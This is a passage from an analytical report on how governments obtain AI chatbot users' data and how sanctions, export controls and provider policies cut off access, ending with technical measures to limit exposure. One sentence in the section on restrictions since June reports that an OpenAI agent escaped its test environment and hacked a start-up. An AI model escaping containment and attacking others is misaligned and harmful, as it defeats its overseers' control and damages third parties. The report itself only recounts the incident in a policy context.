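Many governments could order a provider to hand over the bookkeeper's chats. The best public evidence of how often they do comes from counts that a few providers publish. OpenAI counts requests for account records (non-content), requests for prompts and answers (content), and emergency requests, in which police ask for data without a legal order because someone's life or safety is in danger.

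| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 (18) | 8 (6) | 0 | 37 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

The numbers in brackets are requests that led OpenAI to disclose data. The table omits January to June 2025. The latest row comes from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which gives only the number of requests. OpenAI doesn't break its totals down by country, so a French user can't tell how many requests came from French police or concerned people in France.

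Government requests to OpenAI grew more than twentyfold in two years, from 37 in early 2024 to 794 two years later. The number of users grew much less. Between the last two six-month periods, requests for content nearly doubled and requests for account records almost tripled. If OpenAI disclosed content in 2026 at its late-2025 rate of 83%, it would have handed over chats in response to about 120 requests in six months.

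These numbers are still small for a service of this size. Pfefferkorn put ChatGPT's user base at 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so OpenAI received about 0.4 requests per million weekly users in the second half of that year. In the same period it disclosed content from 84 accounts, or about one for every 9.5 million weekly users. With the same number of users, the 2026 total would be one request per million. Most people's risk is lower than these averages, but the risk is higher for anyone the police are already investigating.

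Pfefferkorn expects the number of requests to keep rising, because other agencies will send their own once they learn that a company can answer them. Google's experience with geofence warrants supports her prediction. After the company began complying with them, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

Microsoft, an older company with many services, received 27,412 police requests for consumer data in the second half of 2025, according to its *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. It disclosed content in about 5% of them, or roughly 1,400 cases. If OpenAI's requests kept growing as fast as they did in early 2026, they would reach Microsoft's total in just under two years. Growth that fast rarely lasts, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI's requests could still rise substantially.

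### What other providers publish

Anthropic received no government requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It also received 20 requests for account records and provided data for seven. Police asked it to preserve data from 29 accounts. Anthropic's list of reports, updated on 23 July 2026, had no figures yet for 2026.

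Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek don't appear to publish anything comparable. Google and Microsoft publish combined totals for all their services, so outsiders can't tell how many requests concerned Gemini or Copilot. A provider that publishes no report may still receive requests, as the xAI warrant described below shows.

Microsoft reports how often it gives American police content that it stores outside the United States for non-American enterprise customers. In the second half of 2025, it did so in response to three of the 190 requests for enterprise data it received. One of the three customers was in the EU or one of its close trading partners, such as Norway or Switzerland. In the previous six months, Microsoft disclosed such content for five customers, including one in the EU that was a contractor to the US government.

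None of the disclosures in the later period involved customer content in Azure, the cloud service through which businesses can rent AI models. But Microsoft generally counts an organisation as an enterprise customer only if it buys more than 50 seats or has an Azure subscription, so these figures would normally exclude an accounting practice with three Microsoft 365 licences.

### The warrants to OpenAI and xAI

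In October 2025 *Forbes* reported on what it called the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, had been chatting online with a person who ran several child abuse websites. The suspect mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of the results. In one prompt, the suspect had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The prompt had nothing to do with the crimes, but its wording was unusual enough to point to a single account.

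Accounts differ on what the agents asked for. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reports that they did not request identifying information, because they already had a suspect. Pfefferkorn, quoting *Forbes*, says they asked for names, addresses, payment data and the user's other conversations. Her version is probably more reliable, since she also discusses the affidavit in detail. Agents who already have a name may also still want proof that the account belongs to that person. OpenAI complied by sending a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

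This was the first such federal warrant to become known, but probably not the first that OpenAI received. OpenAI had already disclosed content in response to 16 requests in 2024. Courts often seal warrants during an investigation, and the press never reports on many of them.

In January 2026 the FBI obtained a warrant for a man's conversations with Grok. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* reports that he was accused of harassing and threatening the husband of a woman he knew. The FBI received prompts that had generated about 200 sexual videos of a woman who closely resembled her. The FBI also alleges that he used Grok to write a complaint to the husband's employer. Agents already knew whose account they wanted, so they didn't have to identify the user from a prompt. xAI publishes no figures on government requests, so outsiders can't tell whether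 this was an isolated request or one of hundreds.

### How OpenAI handles requests about Europeans

OpenAI's American and Irish companies take requests through the same online portal but require different legal documents. For a user in Canada or Brazil, US police can get account records from the American company with a subpoena. For a user in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, OpenAI requires Irish police to have a judge-authorised order, even for a name or payment details. On paper, the Irish company gives users' account records somewhat more protection.

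This policy took effect in January 2026, before the EU's production orders became available in August. If those orders cover ChatGPT, direct requests to OpenAI Ireland could rise quickly.

Both companies promise to notify users before disclosing their data unless the law forbids it. They make exceptions for cases such as emergencies and hacked accounts, and they notify users once a gag order expires. OpenAI doesn't publish how often it gives notice, or how many requests went to each company.

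### Secret demands

US law lets companies report national security demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI reports receiving 0 to 249 such demands in the second half of 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. The demands counted include both national security letters and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The number of affected accounts could be zero or almost three times the 84 accounts from which OpenAI disclosed content to police. Anthropic reports a narrower range, 0 to 99, but only once a year and after a one-year delay. As of July 2026, its latest figure was for 2024.

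The number of accounts affected matters more than the number of orders. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft received fewer than 500 foreign intelligence orders for content, but they affected between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. That is a tiny share of Microsoft's customers, and one person may have several accounts. OpenAI's range for late 2025 shows that demands served on the company affected far fewer accounts.

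The ranges leave out covert collection, because the company receives no demand to count. Microsoft reports that Britain sent it between 500 and 999 orders for content under the CLOUD Act agreement in the first half of 2025, but OpenAI's reports don't list such orders separately, so readers can't tell whether its totals include any. Total intelligence access to AI conversations is therefore unknown, even for the companies that publish the most.

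### Disclosure without a government order

A provider may also give data to the police on its own initiative. Anthropic changed its rules on this in a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, and accounts of the change differ. Gaugr, the blog of an app company, describes a new power to share chats proactively and claims that Anthropic generally required a subpoena, warrant or court order before the change.

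ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compares two versions of Anthropic's privacy policy. The January 2026 version already let Anthropic disclose data to regulatory authorities "to assist in investigations", and to third parties if it decided that this was necessary to protect someone's health or safety. An older version contained nearly the same clause.

The July policy widens the grounds for disclosure in some respects. It names law enforcement explicitly, and it allows disclosure where Anthropic has a "good-faith belief" that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, or to address fraud or "other illegal activity". The old policy mentioned fraud but not illegal activity in general. The new wording is stricter in another respect, because it refers to an "enforceable" government request where the old policy referred only to requests.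 Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the change as added clarity about sharing data with third parties and doesn't mention the police.

The new policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, not business accounts. Anthropic has since replaced it with a version effective from 10 September 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, that version still allows disclosure based on the company's own good-faith assessment.

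*Government Authority Data Disclosure* found clauses reserving the right to disclose user data to government authorities in the terms of 281 of the 343 platforms ConductAtlas tracks, including OpenAI's. These clauses don't show how often companies use that right, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a general count of voluntary disclosures. The Stored Communications Act may be stricter than the clauses. If it covers chatbots, a company can voluntarily disclose the contents of a conversation only in listed situations, such as an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

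The companies do count the reports that US law requires them to make when they find child sexual abuse material. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit organisation that reviews them and passes them to the police. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received, and Anthropic sent 15,079. The number of people involved is smaller, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image. A report can include the user's details and the material itself, so these reports are probably the most common way for police to receive data from an AI company.

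### Private lawsuits and the *New York Times* order

People and companies can also use lawsuits to get data. If a client sued the bookkeeper in California and wanted her ChatGPT records, OpenAI's rules would require the client to serve its Irish company under Irish law, and a Californian subpoena to its American company would not be enough. For users elsewhere, OpenAI accepts civil requests that come through Californian courts, but may object if the requester hasn't first tried to get the data from the user.

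The largest known demand of this kind was to preserve chats, not disclose them. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. *The New York Times* and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, had argued that deleted chats might contain evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles.

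The order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most business customers of OpenAI's API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, the version for universities. It also had no effect on API customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI called the order an overreach and appealed.

*How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports that OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI was also no longer required to keep conversations from the EEA, Switzerland and Britain. For other users, it still held a limited set of data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access.

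While it lasted, the order affected Europeans even though most of them had contracts with an Irish company. If the bookkeeper had deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI might have kept it because of a dispute in New York that didn't involve her. OpenAI said it would use the data only to meet legal obligations, but those include search warrants, so investigators could have asked for chats that users thought they had deleted.

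The publishers later won access to other conversations. Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* reports that OpenAI has to produce a sample of 20 million logs. The court required it to remove identifying details first, but removing all of them reliably is difficult because people often describe themselves, their families and their employers in chats.

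## Cutoffs by sanctions, export controls and provider policy

Unlike a government reading her chats, a cutoff stops the bookkeeper from using her assistant. Sanctions, export controls and the provider's own policy can each cause a cutoff, and they differ in whom they affect, how much warning users get and who can reverse them. The table gives the American versions because the best-documented cutoffs involve American companies.

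| | Sanctions | Export controls | Provider policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Mainly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The provider's terms |
| Who loses the service | People and firms on a Treasury list, firms they own, and residents of embargoed countries | Whoever the Commerce Department specifies, such as a firm, a country or all foreign nationals | Users in countries the provider doesn't serve, and firms with owners there |
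| Notice | None before the listing | Sometimes only a private letter to the provider | From weeks to none |
| Who can lift it | The Treasury or the president | The Commerce Department | The provider |

To use IEEPA, the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury then lists people and firms, and American companies must stop dealing with them and with any firm at least half owned by people or firms on the list. Export controls restrict a technology, so they can cut off users who aren't suspected of anything. Other states have similar tools. For example, Mistral has to obey the EU's sanctions lists, and China restricts exports of some AI technology.

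### The International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. That May, the press reported that Khan had lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. Chavez writes that the company later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reports that it had warned the whole court would lose service unless Khan was cut off.

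The United States later sanctioned several of the court's judges. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* in November 2025 that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his hotel booking in France. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, told the Associated Press that she had lost her credit cards, that e-books she had bought had vanished from her device, and that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, had stopped responding to her. Hers is the closest publicly known case to a sanctioned person losing an AI service. Nobody on a sanctions list is known to have lost a ChatGPT or Claude account, though an American provider that recognised a sanctioned user would probably have to close the account.

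Companies may also shut down before a measure takes effect. In February 2026 the Treasury proposed cutting the Swiss bank MBaer off from the American financial system. According to Chavez, the next day the bank withdrew its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the proposal.

An American provider can also cut off a customer because of sanctions imposed outside the US. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns about 49%. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams accounts and access to its own files. Nayara objected that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. It went to the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft had restored the service by 30 July. Microsoft does so much business in Europe that it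 can't easily ignore EU sanctions, so a customer who checked only the law of the provider's home state would have missed this risk.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations that defend computer systems could use it.

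On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access to the model for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The government believed that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs an export licence for a particular product, without Commerce having to publish a rule or ask for comments.

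Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans, because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider usually knows a user's email address, payment card and rough location, none of which proves citizenship. Under the order, an American living in Lyon could have kept using Fable 5, while a French engineer on a work visa in Seattle could not. Business software makes nationality harder to check, because a company's internal tools may call the model on behalf of foreign staff whom Anthropic never sees. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers to look for such hidden connections, including tools that adopt the newest model automatically.

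Customers had almost no warning. Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a log of service incidents, puts the start of the suspension at 12:50 am on 13 June. If the log uses universal time, that was 8:50 pm in Washington, three and a half hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's older models kept working, so most customers still had service, but at lower quality.

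Anthropic itself may have had more warning. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it had seen only verbal evidence. Anthropic and the administration had also been fighting for months over military use of Claude, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the order was about security.

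The restrictions were lifted in stages. On 26 June a second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fortune reported that the group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, compared with about 200 firms that had access to Mythos before the order (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The letter did not mention Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable.

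The government attached conditions to lifting the controls. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments. A foreign customer of Fable 5 therefore has the service back on terms it had no part in setting and can't enforce.

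### What customers received

Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing *Forbes*, reported that Anthropic offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June. People who already had a paid plan got extra access instead. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access to July 19 Amid User Backlash* reports that Anthropic had promised them Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, so they lost about ten days of it. From 1 July they could spend up to half their weekly allowance on the model, and Anthropic extended this offer twice, to 19 July. Nineteen days at half the allowance nearly makes up for the lost usage, but it didn't help people who needed the model in June.

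After that, the more expensive Max and Team Premium plans still included Fable 5. Pro and Team Standard subscribers had to pay for it by usage and received a one-time $100 credit, according to Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026).

If the bookkeeper had bought a private subscription on 9 June to try Fable 5, she could have used her 14-day right to cancel until 23 June and would not have needed Anthropic's offer. With an older annual plan, she could have asked for a price reduction under the EU's 2019 directive on digital services. The directive doesn't require the provider to be at fault, but she would have had to show that Anthropic had promised that particular model as part of her plan. Nineteen days of a €240 annual plan are worth about €12.50.

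Businesses had more to lose. Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes software for lawyers, had built its product around Fable 5. In a complaint filed on 23 June, it said the shutdown had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion and Anthropic were both American companies, but some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued the US government, not Anthropic, which according to the complaint had only obeyed an order "under threat of enforcement consequences" (quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*).

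### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Legion's strongest argument is that Commerce had no power to make the order. Export law covers the transfer of goods, software and technology. It also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a user who prompts Fable 5 receives only an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the provider's servers.

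The Commerce Department's past practice favours Legion. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power to control remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. The letter also applied to Canadians and Danes, although it relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

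The government's best reply is that a user can extract much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to many questions, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because engineers can also reconstruct source code, with effort, from the finished program that customers receive, yet the regulations don't count giving that program to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, thinks particular answers, such as working instructions for an attack, could count as controlled technology, although a ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters were failing.

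According to the sources, the order looks legally weak. That weakness did not help anyone in June, because Anthropic complied within hours and the controls ended a week after Legion sued. No ruling in the case is publicly known, and a judge may well consider the case moot. Commerce can therefore use the same letter again without a court having ruled on its legality.

The department also faced few internal checks. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that, unlike licence applications, such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). He expected more rules on releases of frontier models, the most capable ones.

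### Restrictions since June

On 26 June, at the administration's request but without a public order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a preview for government-approved partners. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes this as a response to pressure after the Anthropic case. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the wider family of GPT-5.6 models was out by 10 July. For a customer in Lyon, the delay felt much like an export control, but there was no order to challenge because OpenAI had formally made the decision itself.

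Commerce's later rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns chips rather than models. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Overseas data centres serving such companies must also identify their end users (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

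The rule could affect a Singaporean start-up with a Chinese parent that rents processors in Malaysia to run its own open-weight model, but it doesn't stop a French accountant from using an American chatbot. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but excludes many American-owned buyers. Local hosts in those countries may find it harder to expand than American ones.

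In July two members of the House proposed going further by introducing an AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked a start-up, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill is aimed at dangerous models, not foreign users, but Anthropic's case shows that a safety measure can also cut off customers abroad.

### Countries and owners that providers refuse

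OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries they serve, and both lists omit mainland China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Sanctions explain some of these omissions but not China's, because American law doesn't generally forbid selling a chatbot subscription there. In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers in unsupported places about two weeks' notice that it would block their access to its API from 9 July. The Chinese government also blocks ChatGPT.

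In September 2025, Anthropic began refusing service to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country it doesn't serve, wherever the customer operates. A Chinese group's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore or Munich therefore can't use Claude. The Treasury uses a similar threshold but counts only shares held by people it has named, while Anthropic counts shares held by any company based in an unserved country. Anthropic's rule can also affect an excluded company's customers. ByteDance's coding tool Trae, for example, stopped offering Claude to its international users in November 2025.

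A provider can also cut off a customer because of the customer's commercial ties. In June 2025 the coding company Windsurf said that Anthropic had withdrawn most of its direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. The press was reporting at the time that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Windsurf and Anthropic were both American, so using a domestic provider did not protect Windsurf. Chavez cites SpaceX's limits on Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service as another case of a company restricting service without a government order.

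A provider can wrongly conclude that a user has broken its country rules. Amir6, in *None-US Claude users*, describes receiving an email from Anthropic on 17 June saying that "suspicious signals" suggested a breach of its supported country policy. The company closed the account, which the user had held for over two years, and refunded the monthly fee and unused credits. This is a single unconfirmed forum post, but it is plausible because a provider that relies on signals such as internet addresses will sometimes misjudge travellers and people who use a VPN. Users can appeal through the provider's form and submit a utility bill or tax notice as proof of residence.

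### Legal remedies for a cutoff

A customer who sues the provider for breach of contract will usually lose if the provider was obeying a government order. American contract law generally excuses a party when such an order makes performance impracticable, and French law does so for events that a party could neither reasonably foresee nor avoid. The excuse protects the provider from damages for lost business, but the provider normally must refund payments for service it didn't supply. Tech Jacks Solutions notes that service agreements for large customers typically don't cover suspensions ordered by a government either. If Sacks's account of the earlier request is accurate, a French customer could argue that Anthropic foresaw the order, which would weaken the excuse.

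The excuse is weaker when no binding law required the cutoff, and that probably helped Nayara. Its case was also unusually easy to bring in India, where Microsoft has offices and many customers. A Delhi court could have ordered Microsoft to restore service without making it break American law, whereas a French court that ordered an American provider to restore service to someone on the US Treasury's sanctions list would be requiring it to commit an offence in the US.

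Only the government that imposed a restriction can license an exception, and the provider is often the one that applies. In 2019 GitHub, an American company, restricted developers in Iran because of sanctions. It restored full service in January 2021, after the Treasury granted it a licence. During those 18 months, Iranian developers could do little except hope that GitHub would find it worthwhile to apply.

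The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions laws. In *Bank Melli Iran* (2021), a German subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom had cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank on the American sanctions list. The EU's Court of Justice held that the statute applied even though no American authority had ordered the cancellation. If the evidence suggests that a company cut a customer off to comply with American sanctions, the company has to prove that it had another reason. National judges must still weigh how much obeying the statute would hurt the company, and the company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the foreign law.

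The Irish subsidiaries of OpenAI and Anthropic are European companies, so the statute binds them too. But it covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex, which concern Cuba and Iran. The European Parliament has called for the ICC sanctions to be added, but the Commission had not done so by the end of 2025. Even if it did, the statute would not cover an export control letter like the one Anthropic received.

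American courts can stop an unlawful cutoff, sometimes quickly. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government from enforcing the ICC sanctions against two American human rights advocates who worked with the prosecutor's office, because the restrictions probably violated their freedom of speech. Foreigners abroad have a much weaker claim to that protection. Export controls are harder to contest because the 2018 Act excludes most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency's decision. Legion therefore had to argue mainly that the department had exceeded its powers.

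Providers have the best standing to sue, though litigation takes time. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026, after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a judge in California found the designation to be unlawful retaliation in August. A divided appeals court in Washington nevertheless let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked the court to reconsider. Anthropic chose to negotiate over the June order instead of challenging it in court, and negotiating got the models back in 19 days. Its customers had no say in whether it sued or negotiated.

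### The debate over a "kill switch"

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over Fable 5 a "kill switch" and a reason to build European AI. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, argues that they misread the episode. He describes the order as a hasty reaction to a security report, made with the only tool the administration had available. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he says, it could do so without ordering its most profitable companies to turn away customers.

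The events of June fit his reading fairly well. The order affected Americans as much as Europeans, Washington asked no foreign government for anything in return, and the administration had its own reasons to end it quickly. But Reiners still sees reason for Europe to worry. He reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to ask for guaranteed access to American chips and models and returned with nothing, and that controls on frontier models have tightened since. Reiners wants the United States to give that guarantee.

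Chavez is less concerned with Washington's motives, and concludes that only the US government can limit its power to order a cutoff. An American provider can promise to contest an order, keep a copy of its code in Switzerland or let a European partner run its data centres. These promises may slow a cutoff or make it more visible, but none can override a sanctions order. Chavez would let Washington cut off an ally only on stated grounds, such as evading sanctions or stealing model weights. Outside emergencies, the ally would get notice and a chance to fix the problem. Washington would also have to name the law it was using, so that nobody could present the cutoff as the provider's own decision.

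The United States has shown such restraint before. It stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 and later committed to buying satellites that can't degrade it. It has also promised the United Arab Emirates a continued supply of American chips as long as the country keeps to agreed security terms. Chavez wants the limits in a statute, though, because the next administration can drop an official promise, while the sanctions and export control laws stay in force until Congress repeals them.

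Reiners assesses how likely a cutoff is and Chavez assesses who could prevent one, so both can be right. Reiners's argument from cost is strongest for a cutoff of a whole country, which would cost American companies billions. It hardly applies to a cutoff of one person, since closing Khan's mailbox cost Microsoft almost nothing in sales. A French accounting practice probably has less to fear from deliberate coercion than from another hurried order that happens to cover everyone, and a fallback model would keep it working through most such orders. An ICC judge, or a company with a large Russian shareholder, has good reason to worry about a targeted cutoff.

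Chavez's rules would protect only some of these people. They would apply only to allies and trusted partners, and mainly to systems such as hospitals and public services, so the promise to keep essential services running would not cover an Indian refiner or a bookkeeper's subscription. The bookkeeper would still benefit from Chavez's demand that the government choose the narrowest restriction that meets its concern. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to justify its 12 June decision to cover every foreign national.

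## Measures that reduce exposure and what each leaves open

The US government has not adopted rules like the ones Chavez proposes, so customers have to limit their exposure themselves. The cheapest measures reduce the data a provider holds or can read, and the most expensive replace the provider.

### Sending less data

A provider can't hand over what it never received. The bookkeeper in Lyon can call a client "Client 7", delete tax numbers and addresses before she uploads a file, and keep the list of real names on her laptop. Free software such as Microsoft's Presidio can do much of this on her computer, though it misses some names. Removing these details takes her a few minutes per file and sometimes makes the answer worse, because the assistant can't correct an address it doesn't have.

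Replacing names with codes may hide less than the user expects. An olive oil importer with 14 employees and a warehouse fire in March is easy to identify without its name. The provider still has the user's account and payment records, and French tax inspectors can ask the user for the list that matches codes to names. Deleting old chats is less reliable than using codes, because it fails if the provider receives a preservation request first.

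### Zero data retention

OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero data retention to approved business customers, but not to people with ordinary chat accounts. Under this arrangement, the companies discard each prompt and answer after processing. There is normally no extra charge, but customers lose features that need storage, such as saved conversations.

If a contract bars the provider from keeping chats, the provider has no copies of last month's chats to hand over under a warrant. This is why the *New York Times* order had no effect on customers with such a contract. The term gives much less protection against an order about future chats. A US judge can authorise a wiretap in some criminal investigations, and the provider could start keeping copies because every prompt reaches its servers in readable form.

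A zero-retention promise binds only the company that makes it. A French start-up that builds accounting software on Claude may have a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic but store every prompt in its own logs for a year. Contracts also usually make exceptions, for example for data the law requires the provider to keep. A customer that loses money because of a wrong answer will need its own copy of the chat to prove its claim.

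Providers can withdraw zero retention. Anthropic required 30-day retention for Fable 5, so a firm that relied on zero retention had to give it up or stay with an older model. A plausible safety reason for such a rule is that a company has to be able to reread conversations to find misuse spread over many of them. But police can ask for anything a company stores, whatever its reason for storing it. A firm that sent 200 prompts a day to Fable 5 would have had about 6,000 on Anthropic's servers at any time, and one preservation request could have required Anthropic to keep all of them for 90 days. A firm can ask for a contract term that requires notice before the retention period changes, and it should check what its software does when a new model comes out.

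Business customers can also negotiate how the provider responds to government demands. The usual promises are to send investigators to the customer first, contest overly broad orders, and tell the customer when the law allows it. According to Chavez, Google challenged secrecy orders about its enterprise customers in a federal appeals court, and Justice Department guidance from 2017 already favours asking the customer first. These clauses give a customer time and sometimes a chance to object, but they can't override a court order.

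### Regional processing

The bookkeeper could choose a service that runs the model only on servers in the EU. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, recent Claude models have cost about 10% more through a regional endpoint than through a global one. Regional processing can make it easier to comply with the GDPR's transfer rules, and it gives a European regulator a site to inspect. American authorities can still order the company to hand over any data it controls. Regional processing also wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the order that stopped it covered foreign nationals wherever the servers were.

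Keeping data out of the United States can remove a safeguard, because American agencies can intercept cable traffic abroad without court approval. The data's location matters little if the provider is American, since the agencies can also compel its help. German police can also obtain data from a server in Frankfurt.

### Customer-held keys

Cloud services normally encrypt stored files, but the provider usually holds the key and can decrypt them when a court orders it to. With a customer-held key, the process has four steps:

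1. The service encrypts each file with a data key.
2. It locks the data key with a master key, which stays in hardware that the customer controls.
3. To open the file, the service asks the customer's hardware to unlock the data key.
4. The customer's hardware logs the request and can refuse it.

Encrypting files with a master key protects them from an order to the provider only if the key stays outside the provider's systems. Many providers sell "customer-managed" keys. Customers can switch these keys off, but the provider stores them in its key service. Amazon charges about a dollar a month for one, but a court might order Amazon to use it. Renting dedicated key hardware can cost over $1,000 a month, and a customer who loses the master key can no longer decrypt the files.

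Encryption protects stored files, but a model can't make sense of an encrypted prompt. In an ordinary service, the prompt is readable on the provider's servers while the model answers. Suppose a bookkeeper encrypts 500 tax files with her own key and asks an assistant to summarise one. The provider can read that file and could be ordered to copy it, but the other 499 stay encrypted. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data, but it is still far too slow for large models.

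A key also doesn't protect data from a state that can compel the person holding it. In France, refusing to hand over a key in some criminal investigations is punishable by up to three years in prison and a €270,000 fine. A government can also put pressure on the provider, as Britain's did before Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection there.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects much of the data that customer-held keys leave exposed. A processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts everything in it with a key that never leaves the chip, so the machine's operator sees only scrambled data. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software requests a signed report from the chip identifying the program that is running, a step called attestation. The software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, compares the program with an approved version,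 and then encrypts the prompt so that only the protected area can decrypt it. If the provider later receives a warrant, it has no readable copy to hand over, as long as the approved program doesn't save one.

The slowdown is fairly small. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran language models on Nvidia's H100 chip with the protection on and off. The protected chip produced 4–8% less text in the same time, and the gap shrank as prompts got longer and the chip handled more prompts at once. On Intel processors, output fell by less than 10% and response times rose by less than 20%. Chavez considers the technology promising for running models but incomplete, especially for training large ones.

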